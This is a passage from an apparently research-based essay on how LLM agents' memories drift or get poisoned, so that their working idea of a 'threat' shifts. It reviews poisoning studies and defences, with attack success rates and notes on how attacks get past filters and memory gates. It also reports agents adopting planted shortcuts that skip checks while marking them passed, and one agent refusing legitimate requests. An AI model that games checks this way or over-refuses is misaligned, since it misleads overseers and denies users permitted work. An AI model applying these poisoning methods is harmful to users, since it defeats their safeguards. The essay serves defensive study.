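Memories can also change because the agent keeps rewriting them. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call this semantic drift in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, which proposes SSGM, a design for governing what enters and leaves an agent's memory. In their example of drift, a user says he likes mildly spicy food. The agent shortens this to "likes spicy food", later rewrites it as "loves very spicy food", and ends up recommending ghost pepper wings.

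The same could happen to a sound observation about sign-ins. "Some thieves sign in from hotels, usually just after a password reset" might become "thieves often sign in from hotels", and then "hotel sign-ins are threats". The first version describes evidence that a thief may be present, but the last is a criterion for what counts as a threat. Nobody lied to the agent, and each rewrite looks like a fair summary of the one before.

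Lam and colleagues measure drift with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text so that similar texts get similar lists. If M_T is the memory after T updates and K_true is what the memory ought to contain, the drift is

δ = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K_true)),

where E gives the embedding and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An engineer could compute this every night at little cost.

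Comparing embeddings would be a poor way to detect concept shift, however. "A hotel sign-in is a threat" and "a hotel sign-in is not a threat" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close even though they lead to opposite decisions. One altered line among a thousand notes would hardly change the overall measurement, while a good summary may register as drift because it is shorter than the original.

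Nobody has K_true either. Lam and colleagues suggest using an unalterable log of what the agent observed. That would help in the spicy food example, but the security agent's log contains the stranger's comment. The measure detects only departures from what the agent read, so a memory that repeated the comment faithfully would match the log whether or not the comment was true.

Lam and colleagues also argue that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewrites is at most Tε. Cosine distances do not add up this way. Rotating a vector by 10 degrees puts it at a distance of 0.015 from the original, and rotating it another 10 degrees in the same direction brings the total to 0.060, about four times as much rather than twice. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a conceptual design and report no experiment.

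A simpler model illustrates how quickly a qualification can disappear. If each rewrite keeps the words "usually just after a password reset" with an assumed probability of 0.9, they survive n rewrites with probability 0.9ⁿ. That probability falls below half at the seventh rewrite and is 35% after ten.

Real summaries seem to lose more at first and less afterwards. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no program that merely wraps the original. The rules appeared only in the first message, so they survived compaction only if the summary restated them. About one of the three rules was missing after the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth.

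The first summary kept two-thirds of the rules, and about a third were left after ten summaries. This means each summary after the first kept roughly 93% of the rules that remained. If every summary had kept only two-thirds, fewer than 2% would have been left. The 93% figure is a rough estimate, since only some runs reached a tenth summary and the models varied a great deal.

A company might not notice such a loss. For the two models with the longest context windows that compacted often enough to test, more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores. The agents could reread their own code from disk, but the rules existed only in their context. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A definition of "threat" that an employee gives in conversation resembles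 the dropped instructions.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a related decline in agents that distil their experience into written lessons. Their performance improved briefly or levelled off and then fell, in some cases below that of the same agents with no memory. The underlying experiences stayed the same, so the rewriting caused the decline. A stream of near-identical cases produced lessons that fit those cases but failed on others, and the same could happen to a security agent that spends a week on hotel thefts. But the experiments measured task success, and an agent can fail at a task for many reasons without having changed what it counts as a user, a threat or an adversary.

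### False records of past success

Some agents save a record of each task they complete and look up similar records before starting the next one. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) exploited this in a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o. They gave it a document that looked like ordinary project notes but contained code. When the agent ran it, the code created a memory of 110 supposed successes. A hundred of these described sensible methods, while the other ten described shortcuts labeled as safe, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed.

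Srivastava and He then ran 12 ordinary requests through the agent's search function. It returned 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were false. A random draw of 48 would have included about four false ones. The search combined the records that shared the most words with the request and those with the closest embeddings, so a false record needed to rank high on only one of the two measures.

The 47.9% figure probably overstates the danger to a typical agent. Srivastava and He wrote both the false records and the requests, and the attack works only if the agent runs code it finds in documentation. That code also created the whole memory, including the harmless records, whereas a working agent might have thousands of genuine records competing with ten false ones. The figure measures only the share of retrieved records that were false. Srivastava and He say the agent then adopted the shortcuts,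 but they don't say how often.

Their attack is still unusually relevant to goal concepts because the agent learns from examples. If an agent imitated a record in which skipping a check counts as a successful validation, it would be using a looser standard for "validated", even though the record contains no command and no false claim about the user's data.

### Write and retrieval policies

Dash and colleagues compared two agents that manage memory differently. OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, saves relatively little and reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes saves more freely, compacts its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, and copies the contents into the system prompt at the start of every session. Both agents ran gpt-oss-120b, so the difference between them is not due to the model.

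The researchers used 3,240 test cases, each of which planted text in something the agent would read, such as an email or a file. They checked whether the text's content had reached memory. If it had, they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the content affected the response. The table's "later effect" columns give percentages of the cases in which the content reached memory.

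| Planted text | OpenClaw: reached memory | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: reached memory | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until compaction picks it up | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
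| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that the agent turns into a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The chance that a false fact both enters memory and affects the later session, found by multiplying the two rates, is about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. Both policies contribute to that gap. For orders that wait for the user's agreement, the agents stored nearly the same share, so most of the difference must arise when they read their memory. Hermes has the stored text in its context in every session, while OpenClaw may never retrieve it.

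Dash and colleagues compared two agents instead of changing one policy at a time within a single agent, so some other difference between the agents could explain part of the gap. They also used only one model, and they supplied some kinds of material, including emails and web pages, in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it. The agents' designers still face an awkward choice, because saving generously and retrieving automatically also make an agent useful over many sessions.

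### From the first session to the twentieth

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tracked planted text through much longer sequences of work. They combined AgentDojo tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack, into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. In the main experiment, they planted only one instruction, in a tool result in the first session. Every later session began with a fresh context, so the instruction could affect those sessions only through memory.

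They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. For the last column, a second model had rewritten the planted text, using a description of the memory system and the results of earlier attempts.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it returned the text | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Obeyed, after rewriting |
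|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so their differences arose after storage. Graphiti, for instance, keeps whole episodes but answers a search with short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, it had stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the instruction.

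Letta keeps some notes in a core section that it supplies to the agent in every session, whatever the task. In one run, an instruction about sending an email entered that section after the first session and was still at the top of the list of memories supplied to the agent before session 20.

In a run with Memora, the planted text reached the agent indirectly. Memora stores short facts with links to the episodes they came from, and it follows those links to provide background. A search returned 12 facts, and the poisoned episode was not among the direct results, but one harmless fact linked to it, so Memora retrieved the episode too. Someone who checked each fact for hostile content would have found nothing wrong with that one.

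Planted text also multiplied. When an agent obeyed the instruction, its memory could record the action, and that record then looked like a precedent. In the A-MEM runs, when planted content returned in a later task, about 40% of the time it included entries that the system had created or altered after the first session. Deleting the original note would have left those entries in place.

A well-filled memory offers some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, the agent obeyed in none of the later tasks with Letta and in 1.5% to 5.3% of them with the other systems. The 5.3% was for Memora, where these tasks were spread widely enough that 45.2% of runs included at least one. An agent that has worked for a company for months is therefore harder to influence through any one page than a new agent, but a single success may be enough for the attacker.

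### The memory results in AgentLAB

Jiang and colleagues, whose shopping test made agents less frugal, also tested memory. They hid short statements worded as user preferences, such as uploading reports automatically, in emails, code comments and product pages. The memory system stored these statements as facts about the user. When the agent received a risky request in a later session, the false preferences made compliance seem normal.

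The attack succeeded in 38.8% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 5.3% for the same model in the shopping test, which Jiang and colleagues call objective drifting. The two tests differ in almost everything besides memory, so the gap does not show that memory makes the model seven times as vulnerable. The shopping agent had a harmless task and failed if it paid too much compared with a clean run. The agent with memory faced requests it was supposed to refuse and failed if it carried them out. The attackers also used different methods and had different numbers of attempts.

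Comparing the shopping and memory tests gives only weak evidence about the effect of memory, because four of the six models, including GPT-5.1, did worse at shopping. Isolating that effect would require giving a model the same risky requests with and without the planted preferences.

### A stored instruction, a false fact and a criterion

A harmful note can change what the agent does, what it believes about a case, or which cases it puts in a category. The difference is visible when the agent judges a hotel sign-in that the customer has already confirmed by phone.

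| Kind of note | Example | What the agent does with the confirmed sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Lock the account after any hotel sign-in" | Calls it harmless but locks the account |
| False fact | "Thieves control this hotel's network" | Calls it harmless and lets her in |
| Criterion | "An unfamiliar location is a threat, whoever signs in" | Calls it a threat and locks the account |

Only the criterion produces concept shift, though a note can combine the kinds. The comment about the company's policy is a false statement of fact, but because it misreports the company's own definition, an agent that believes it will adopt a new criterion. An instruction may also depend on a criterion that it leaves undefined, like the line about bullies in MJ Rathbun's personality file.

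MemoryDojo tested stored instructions, AgentLAB tested false preferences, which are false facts about the user, and Dash and colleagues tested both instructions and false facts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared the two directly across seven models. When the planted content was in memory, instructions succeeded in 32.4% of cases and false facts in 40.7%. They suggest that a false fact can be more effective because the agent does not have to depart from its task. In one example, where the false fact was in the conversation history and not in memory, a user asks the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deletes a different one because it uses the attacker's product number. With GPT-5.4, however, instructions were more effective, succeeding in 35.2% of cases compared with 14.0% for false facts.

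An attack that fails at first may succeed in a later session. When false facts had entered Qwen3.5-Plus's memory without causing harm, the researchers gave the agent another relevant request in a new session. The total success rate among stored facts rose from 60.7% to 94.3%.

None of these studies tested a stored criterion directly. The closest are MemoryGraft's false records of success and the similar ones Dash and colleagues used, because an agent might infer a standard from them. Zhan and colleagues included outside procedures that became standing rules, but they measured whether the rule still identified its source and whether the agent then took one specified action. None of these researchers asked an agent to sort the same cases before and after a note entered its memory.

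An investigator could also use the 200 sign-in records to test memory. She would have the agent label them in one new session before it read the comment about hotels and in another afterwards, so that only memory could connect the two. Then she would delete the note and repeat the labelling. If the old labels returned, the note had caused the shift. Otherwise, she would have to search for later entries that the note had influenced, such as a record of accounts the agent had locked because of it. That search would be much easier if the memory tied each claim to its evidence, as *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes. Without such links, a record that reads "locked account after hostile sign-in from hotel" looks like independent confirmation of the rule that produced it.

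## Safeguards that hold definitions steady

Deleting the note about hotels repairs the agent only after it has locked people out. The company would rather prevent unvetted content from changing the meaning of "threat". This prevention is called anchoring here, and the company can attempt it by changing the wording of its instructions, the text that reaches the model, the model's training, the program that carries out the model's actions, or the agent's memory.

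Most of the available methods are designed to stop prompt injection, so published results usually report how often an attacker got an agent to do something. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts about two dozen such defences into six families: detection, prompt engineering, fine-tuning, system design, runtime checks and enforced policies. All of them try to protect the agent's tool calls. Even if a defence did that perfectly, the agent's idea of a threat could still change, because an article can redefine a word without giving an order.

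### Written definitions

Anthropic published the current constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution defines "user", in the sense of someone who may direct the model, by naming Claude's principals and treating instructions in documents and tool results as information. It doesn't define "threat" or identify a particular company's users.

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate a model's judgement rather than give it fixed rules. It grants that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but it thinks they fail in situations nobody foresaw. It makes exceptions where errors would be very serious, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. The last exception seems to cover the security agent's definition of a threat, because thieves write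 part of what the agent reads and gain if that definition narrows. Anthropic leaves the company to write that rule, and warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave tool outputs no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegated it. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new edition with an updated chain of command and a subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this subsection as guidance on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

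That guidance makes the source of a memory more important. If the security agent has a note that the company treats hotel sign-ins as attacks, the note looks like the kind of evidence about intentions that a model should consider. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. The travelling customer is a hard case, and a company can't expect a general document to settle it.

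The company can write its own definition. For example, it could say that a sign-in is a threat only if somebody made it without the account holder's permission, and that an unfamiliar location is a reason to check who signed in but never enough by itself to call the sign-in a threat. It could include an example of a harmless sign-in, such as one by the travelling customer, and an example of a threat, such as one by a thief with a stolen code. It should also name the staff who may change the definition, so that the agent has grounds to disregard a stranger's version.

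A definition like this is easy to add, and there is some evidence that explicit wording helps. In the trading simulation by Arike and colleagues, a more forceful statement of the goal nearly eliminated drift. But models don't always apply the rules they are given, as the reversed grading criteria showed. Noor and Jiang's agent refused legitimate requests even when its stored rule contained the right exception. The company should also put the definition in the system prompt or in a file that the harness reloads, because instructions given in conversation often disappear when the harness compacts the history.

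### Reminders and filters

Jiang and colleagues tested a reminder and a filter. The reminder repeated the user's request in every round of interaction to keep it in front of the model as outside text accumulated. The filter checked outside text before the model used it. It was DeBERTa, a small language model, trained further to recognise malicious instructions in tool results. The table shows attack success rates in the shopping test, where planted remarks made agents less frugal, and in the memory test, where false preferences made risky requests seem normal.

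| Model | Shopping: no defence | Shopping: reminder | Shopping: filter | Memory: no defence | Memory: reminder | Memory: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 25.3% | 48.0% | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% | 34.6% | 24.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% | 51.3% | 27.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% | 67.3% | 43.2% | 55.1% |
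| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 8.1% | 32.7% |

In the shopping test, the filter worked better than the reminder for the four most vulnerable models but made no difference for the other two. In the memory test, the reminder worked better for every model except GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the attackers revised their memory texts until a judge model rated them inconspicuous enough to escape detection. A sentence about how a user likes to upload files also contains little that a filter for instructions could detect.

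In a third test, planted text was meant to add a harmful task to the user's own. The reminder barely helped GPT-5.1, whose rate fell from 21.5% to 20.8%, while the filter cut it to 2.8%. This makes sense because an agent can remember the user's task and still do another one alongside it.

The rates measured with the reminder are less precise than they look, because they probably come from small runs. They are all multiples of 1/29 in the shopping test and of 1/37 in the memory test. The rates without a defence are not, so the two sets of runs may have covered different cases. If GPT-5.1's 31.0% means 9 cases out of 29, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 49%. For GPT-5.1 alone, the difference between 27.0% and 38.5% in the memory test could be chance, but five of the six models show the same pattern, which makes chance less likely.

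Repeating a request's wording does not restore its original meaning. An agent that has come to equate good value with durability will still read "find good value" that way after a hundred reminders. The company could have the harness repeat its definition instead, but a 400-token definition added after each of 100 tool calls would take up 40,000 tokens of context. Jiang and colleagues did not test this or report the overhead of their defences.

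Filters for security logs face a harder problem, because ordinary logs are full of descriptions of attacks. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) used a language model to decide whether a log line only described an attack or contained orders for the agent. They hid harmful requests from public test collections in 200 log lines, disguising some requests with encodings or lookalike letters. When asked directly, the model detected 50 of them (25.0%). With filtering software around the model, the system detected 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary lines.

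The median time per line rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because every line that passed needed three model calls in a row. At that speed, the researchers' single machine would take about 39 hours to process one day's 10,000 events from the company in the earlier example. Koutidis and colleagues tried having a smaller model screen the lines first and pass on only the suspicious ones. The median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58.0% of the planted requests.

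Attackers can also target the model that does the filtering. Ji and colleagues designed an attack on these models that raised the success rate nearly fivefold against certain defences. But for goal concepts, the larger problem is text that even a perfect filter would let through. Canale's successful cover stories reported an urgent repair and gave no orders. A news article about thefts from hotels describes attacks, and a security agent is supposed to read such descriptions.

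### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also train a model to give less weight to text with less authority. OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy for this purpose in 2024. Its researchers automatically generated examples in which instructions from different sources conflicted, then trained a model to follow the higher-ranked source. System messages ranked highest, followed by user messages, then the model's own outputs, then tool outputs.

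SecAlign, a later method that Ji and colleagues describe, uses triples of an input, a desirable response and an undesirable one. Suppose that an input x contains a log entry with a planted order to call it harmless. The desirable response y⁺ is an honest assessment of the entry, and the undesirable response y⁻ is the verdict the attacker wants. Direct preference optimisation, the kind of training that SecAlign uses, minimises

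loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the model during training, π₀ is the same model beforehand, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the honest assessment more likely relative to the attacker's verdict. The model learns from these comparisons what to do with a planted order. They don't teach it what to do with an article that contains no order but uses "threat" more broadly than the company does.

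OpenAI reports that more recent training of this kind, using tasks in which models must prioritise instructions by trust level, makes them more responsive to safety specifications in system prompts and more resistant to injections in tool outputs. Such training has clearly worked against crude attacks. *On Task, Off Track* found that Meta-SecAlign, a model with this kind of defence built in, rarely followed unrelated commands, but text that stayed close to the user's request succeeded far more often.

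Gradual attacks also get past some models that resist a single direct order. Jiang and colleagues planted one message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first, and the attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.1% of cases. The rate rose to 21.5% when they broke the task into steps and gave the agent a plausible reason for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both versions every time.

A developer could adapt the method to definitions. The input would contain the company's definition of a threat, a week of articles about hotels, and a sign-in whose facts are all on record. The desirable response would be the label the definition requires. The developer would also need examples in which a relevant new fact in an article, such as a method for stealing security codes, changes the correct label. Without them, the model might learn to ignore the articles. Wang and colleagues found that models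 readily learn shortcuts of this sort when they are supposed to be learning about roles.

A developer can't train a separate model for each company's definition of a user, so training would have to teach models to keep to whatever definition the system prompt contains. OpenAI's result on safety specifications suggests that this is feasible, but it is easier to measure whether a model follows a specification than whether it still uses a word the same way after a week of reading.

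### A plan fixed before the agent reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, protects an agent by separating the choice of steps from the reading of untrusted text, without changing the model's training. For example, if the security employee asks the agent to lock every account with a threatening sign-in in the past hour, CaMeL chooses the steps for that request separately from reading any untrusted text in the sign-in records.

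1. A language model that sees only this request writes a short program. The program fetches the sign-ins, asks of each whether it is a threat, and locks the account if the answer is yes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Text in the log can't add a step.
3. For each sign-in, the program passes the record to another language model, which has no tools and can return only "yes" or "no".
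4. The interpreter keeps track of where every value came from. Before it locks an account, it checks the company's policy, for example that the account number must come from the sign-in log.

If an attacker plants an order to email the customer list to an outsider, nothing happens, because the program contains no step that sends email and the model that reads the order cannot send one. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

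An attacker can still influence the judgement "is this a threat?" because the model that makes it has to read the attacker's text. A false clearance in the log could turn a "yes" into a "no", and the program would then run exactly as written and leave a thief's session open. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, noting that planted text can still distort a summary if it leaves the flow of data unchanged.

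CaMeL can't easily exclude the articles about hotels either. If the program searches for recent signs of account theft and adds them to the question, the articles influence what counts as a threat. Without this search, the definition doesn't change, but the agent learns nothing about new methods of theft. Tracking the origin of each value doesn't solve this problem, because attackers also write part of the sign-in log, so a policy against locking accounts based on untrusted text would prevent every lock.

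The company could do better by putting the definition in the program. The model that reads the log would report only facts, such as whether the code was valid and whether the customer had confirmed the sign-in, and the program would use these to decide whether the sign-in was a threat. No article could then change the rule, although a false statement in the log could still lead the model to report something false. This approach suits "threat" in its narrow sense, but a program for "adversary" would be much harder to write because that term depends on why a person acted.

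### A closed list of actions

Koutidis and colleagues limit what their agent can do after it makes its judgement. Besides the filter, their system has a short list of permitted actions: block a network address, end a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script the company has prepared. The model picks an action and supplies a target, such as an address. Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list, that the target has the right format, and that the resulting command uses only approved programs and contains no dangerous characters.

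The researchers tested this on 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The model proposed 41 actions, and the researchers had set the system to require a person's approval before carrying out any of them.

| Attack | Alerts | Actions proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 26 | 36 | All blocked the attacker's address, as they should have |
| Opening a remote command line | 14 | 1 | Right action, but a target in the wrong format, which the software would have rejected |
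| Misusing a valid account | 14 | 4 | All blocked an address, and none disabled the account |

Koutidis and colleagues call the last result "intent drift" towards the most prominent detail in the log. They count it as contained because blocking an address is a permitted action. But a thief with a valid password can move to another address, so an action can be permitted and still be inadequate. The researchers note that the choice of action and target remains open to attack.

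The same gap would let the agent lock out the travelling customer, because "disable user" is on the list, her account name has the right format, and the command contains nothing dangerous. The list still reduces the harm when the agent's concept of "threat" has become too broad, since the worst the agent can do to her is disable her account or delete a file. The list offers no protection when the concept has become too narrow, because an agent that no longer counts stolen passwords as a threat proposes no action for the software to check.

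Human approval would catch some mistakes of the first kind. The model took 19 to 58 seconds to propose each action, which matters little if a person has to read it anyway, but review could take a lot of staff time. With the broader concept in the earlier example, the agent raised about 500 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours.

### Source labels and protected memory

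Ji and colleagues assume that an agent's memory is trustworthy and that only tool results can be hostile, as a good deal of earlier work does. A company that relied on defences based on this assumption could still have a stranger's comment in its agent's notes.

The simplest precaution is to store each claim with its source. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, an instruction to do this prevented most cases in which models stored a claim with too much authority. With such a label, the agent could see that the sentence about hotels came from a reader's comment. The agent still has to act on the label, and that part of the study did not measure whether agents do.

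Lam and colleagues propose enforcing the distinction in software. In SSGM, their untested design for governing memory, a gate admits a stored item to the context only if it carries a cryptographic signature from a trusted source, the person asking has permission to read it, and it is recent enough. A signature proves which program wrote a note, so if the agent summarised the comment and signed the summary, the signature would be valid even though the claim came from a stranger.

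The test of age can also work against a definition. Lam and colleagues borrow a formula that gives each item the weight

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ),

where Δτ is the time since the agent last retrieved it, η sets how quickly items fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. Suppose η is 30 days and κ is 1. A false note about hotels that the agent retrieves every week never falls below a weight of 0.79. A correct rule about contractors that nobody has needed for 90 days falls to 0.05 and would probably disappear. Definitions should therefore be exempt from this kind of forgetting.

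Another gate in the same design checks each note the agent proposes to store against a protected set of core facts and rejects notes that contradict them. If the core contains the rule that an unfamiliar location is never enough to make a sign-in a threat, the gate should reject "hotel sign-ins are threats". If the core contains only "protect our users from threats", the gate lets the note in because nothing contradicts it. The gate can therefore protect a definition only if the company has written one. It also slows down every write, and Lam and colleagues warn that a strict gate may reject legitimate changes, such as a customer's new address.

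A simpler form of write protection keeps definitions in a file that the agent can read but not edit. A read-only SOUL.md would have prevented MJ Rathbun from rewriting its character. But the agent can still write a note elsewhere that reinterprets the protected file, so the company also needs a way to notice when the definition the agent uses has changed.

### A reference copy

Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unalterable log of everything the agent observed and periodically rebuilding the working memory from it. They argue that this caps the accumulated error, however long the agent runs. They assume that errors simply add up, which the rotation example contradicts, but frequent rebuilding still limits how long a distortion like "loves very spicy food" can last. Rebuilding can't correct the stranger's comment, because that comment is in the log too.

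For a goal concept, a better reference is a set of cases that people have already labelled, such as the 200 sign-in records. The company would save a dated copy of the agent's memory each night and have the agent label the records twice with the old copy and twice with the new one, to separate a real change from random variation. At the 0.31 seconds that Koutidis and colleagues measured for a single classification, a small model would produce these 800 labels in about four minutes, though an agent that loads its memory each time would need longer. If the labels had changed, the company could restore the last copy that passed and look for the note that caused the change.

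This check can detect a changed criterion whatever caused it, including ordinary articles and the agent's own rewriting. But it will miss the shift if none of the 200 records involves a hotel, and Lampinen and colleagues' results with Gemma suggest that unrelated cases may hardly change. Someone also has to update the records when customers and thieves change their habits.

### DriftGuard

A nightly check can't identify which of the five memories in front of the agent is about to cause a bad decision. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this purpose in *DriftGuard*. They use the term "memory drift" for any case where a misleading memory changes what an agent does. In their example, an agent that books flights retrieves several memories, including one that looks suspicious but is harmless and one that looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Judging the memories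 by their wording would flag the wrong one, so the researchers wanted to know what would happen if each memory were different.

The researchers reran the agent from the same point with one memory altered. A language model rewrote that memory to remove anything that looked harmful and keep the rest. The researchers then recorded whether the agent chose a different action, an attack stopped succeeding, a policy violation disappeared, or a failed task now succeeded. They repeated each comparison three times and took the majority result. With four memories, one decision required 12 altered reruns, which is far too slow for an agent at work.

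Pan and colleagues therefore used the results to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict the four outcomes from what is known before the agent acts. DriftGuard takes the highest of the four predicted probabilities as a memory's risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

The table shows how well the detector found harmful memories when the agent ran GPT-5.6 Luna. MPBench is the set of tests by Dash and colleagues. The last column gives the share of alarms that are attacks, calculated with the earlier formula.

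| Test set | Memories that cause drift | AUROC | Caught, at a 10% false-alarm rate | Share of flagged memories that cause drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 66.8% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 72.6% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 55.2% | 19% |

The best alternative, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, caught 53.2%, 56.2% and 39.8% at the same false-alarm rate. DriftGuard is a clear improvement, but on MPBench it would miss nearly half of the harmful memories, and about four in five of the memories it flagged would be harmless. Its predictions depend heavily on the history of the task. Without that history, a summary score for detection on AgentPoison fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the same note can evidently be harmless in one situation and harmful in another.

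DriftGuard worked better as a defence than these rates might suggest. Pan and colleagues ran three kinds of memory attack on three other sets of tasks. Attacks succeeded between 19.7% and 77.4% of the time without a defence and between 3.3% and 6.2% with DriftGuard, and the agents completed more of their ordinary tasks in all nine combinations of attack and task set. This is partly because DriftGuard rewrote any memory with a predicted risk above a threshold of 3% to 9%, depending on the tasks, and a careful rewrite of a harmless note does little damage. DriftGuard added an average of 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task, compared with 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens for A-MemGuard, the closest competitor.

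DriftGuard may be less useful against a note that changes a definition, because the model that rewrites a memory has to identify which part is harmful. It can recognise a stranger's payment address, but "hotel sign-ins are threats" could be the company's own policy. Without the company's definition or a source label, the model has no good basis for changing the sentence.

Duplicates can also hide a note's effect. Suppose two notes both say that hotel sign-ins are threats. If either one is altered, the other remains, so the agent makes the same decision and neither note appears to matter. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. Planted text often multiplied in the A-MEM runs by Yang and colleagues.

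### The safeguards compared

The table shows how each safeguard affects concept shift and the four changes that are easy to mistake for it. Concept drift is a change in the world, so the last column shows how each safeguard affects the agent's ability to keep up with it. An asterisk marks entries based on an experiment, and the other entries are inferred from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Concept shift | False fact | Goal drift | Planted command | Concept drift |
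|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Helps in the cases it covers | Little help | Helps* | Helps if it says who may give orders | Someone must revise it |
| Repeated request | Helps only if it repeats the definition | Helps most models* | Helps* | Little help for some models* | No effect |
| Filter for commands | Lets ordinary articles through | Helps less than a reminder for most models* | Helps the more vulnerable models* | Helps* | No effect if it passes ordinary news |
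| Training to rank sources | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Helps, but less when the text is close to the task* | May teach the model to ignore news |
| Plan fixed in advance | Helps if the program contains the rule | No help | Prevents new steps | Prevents new steps*, but not a distorted judgement | Someone must revise the program |
| Closed list of actions | Limits harm if the concept broadens | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | No effect |
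| Source labels in memory | Distinguish a stranger's definition from the company's | Let the agent discount the claim | Little help | Show who gave the order | No effect |
| Write gate | Blocks notes that contradict a written definition | Blocks notes that contradict a core fact | Little help | Little help | May block true updates |
| Labelled reference cases | Detect it in the cases they cover | Do not detect it | Detect it if the agent also chooses actions | Detect it only if it affects those cases | Someone must add new cases |
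| DriftGuard | Unknown | Helps with forged records of past tasks* | Unknown | Helps* | Unknown |

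## Whether a goal concept should stay fixed

A write gate that keeps strangers' definitions out of an agent's memory can also keep out a true update. The case for accepting that cost is that only the company should decide what its instructions mean. It can be set out as an argument for anchoring:

1. The principal decides what the goal means.
2. Unvetted content carries no authority from the principal.
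3. An agent that changes a criterion changes the goal.
4. So unvetted content should not change a criterion, though it may supply facts.

If a new criterion for "threat" amounts to a new goal, and only the company may set the goal, then the agent must not adopt a new criterion from an article that lacks the company's authority. This argument is valid, but there are serious objections to both premises.

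### Instructions that nobody finished writing

Companies can't decide what their words mean in every case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann made the general point in 1945 with his idea of open texture. Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019) that a word has open texture if a case could arise in which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but gave off a new kind of radiation. People would have to decide whether to call it gold.

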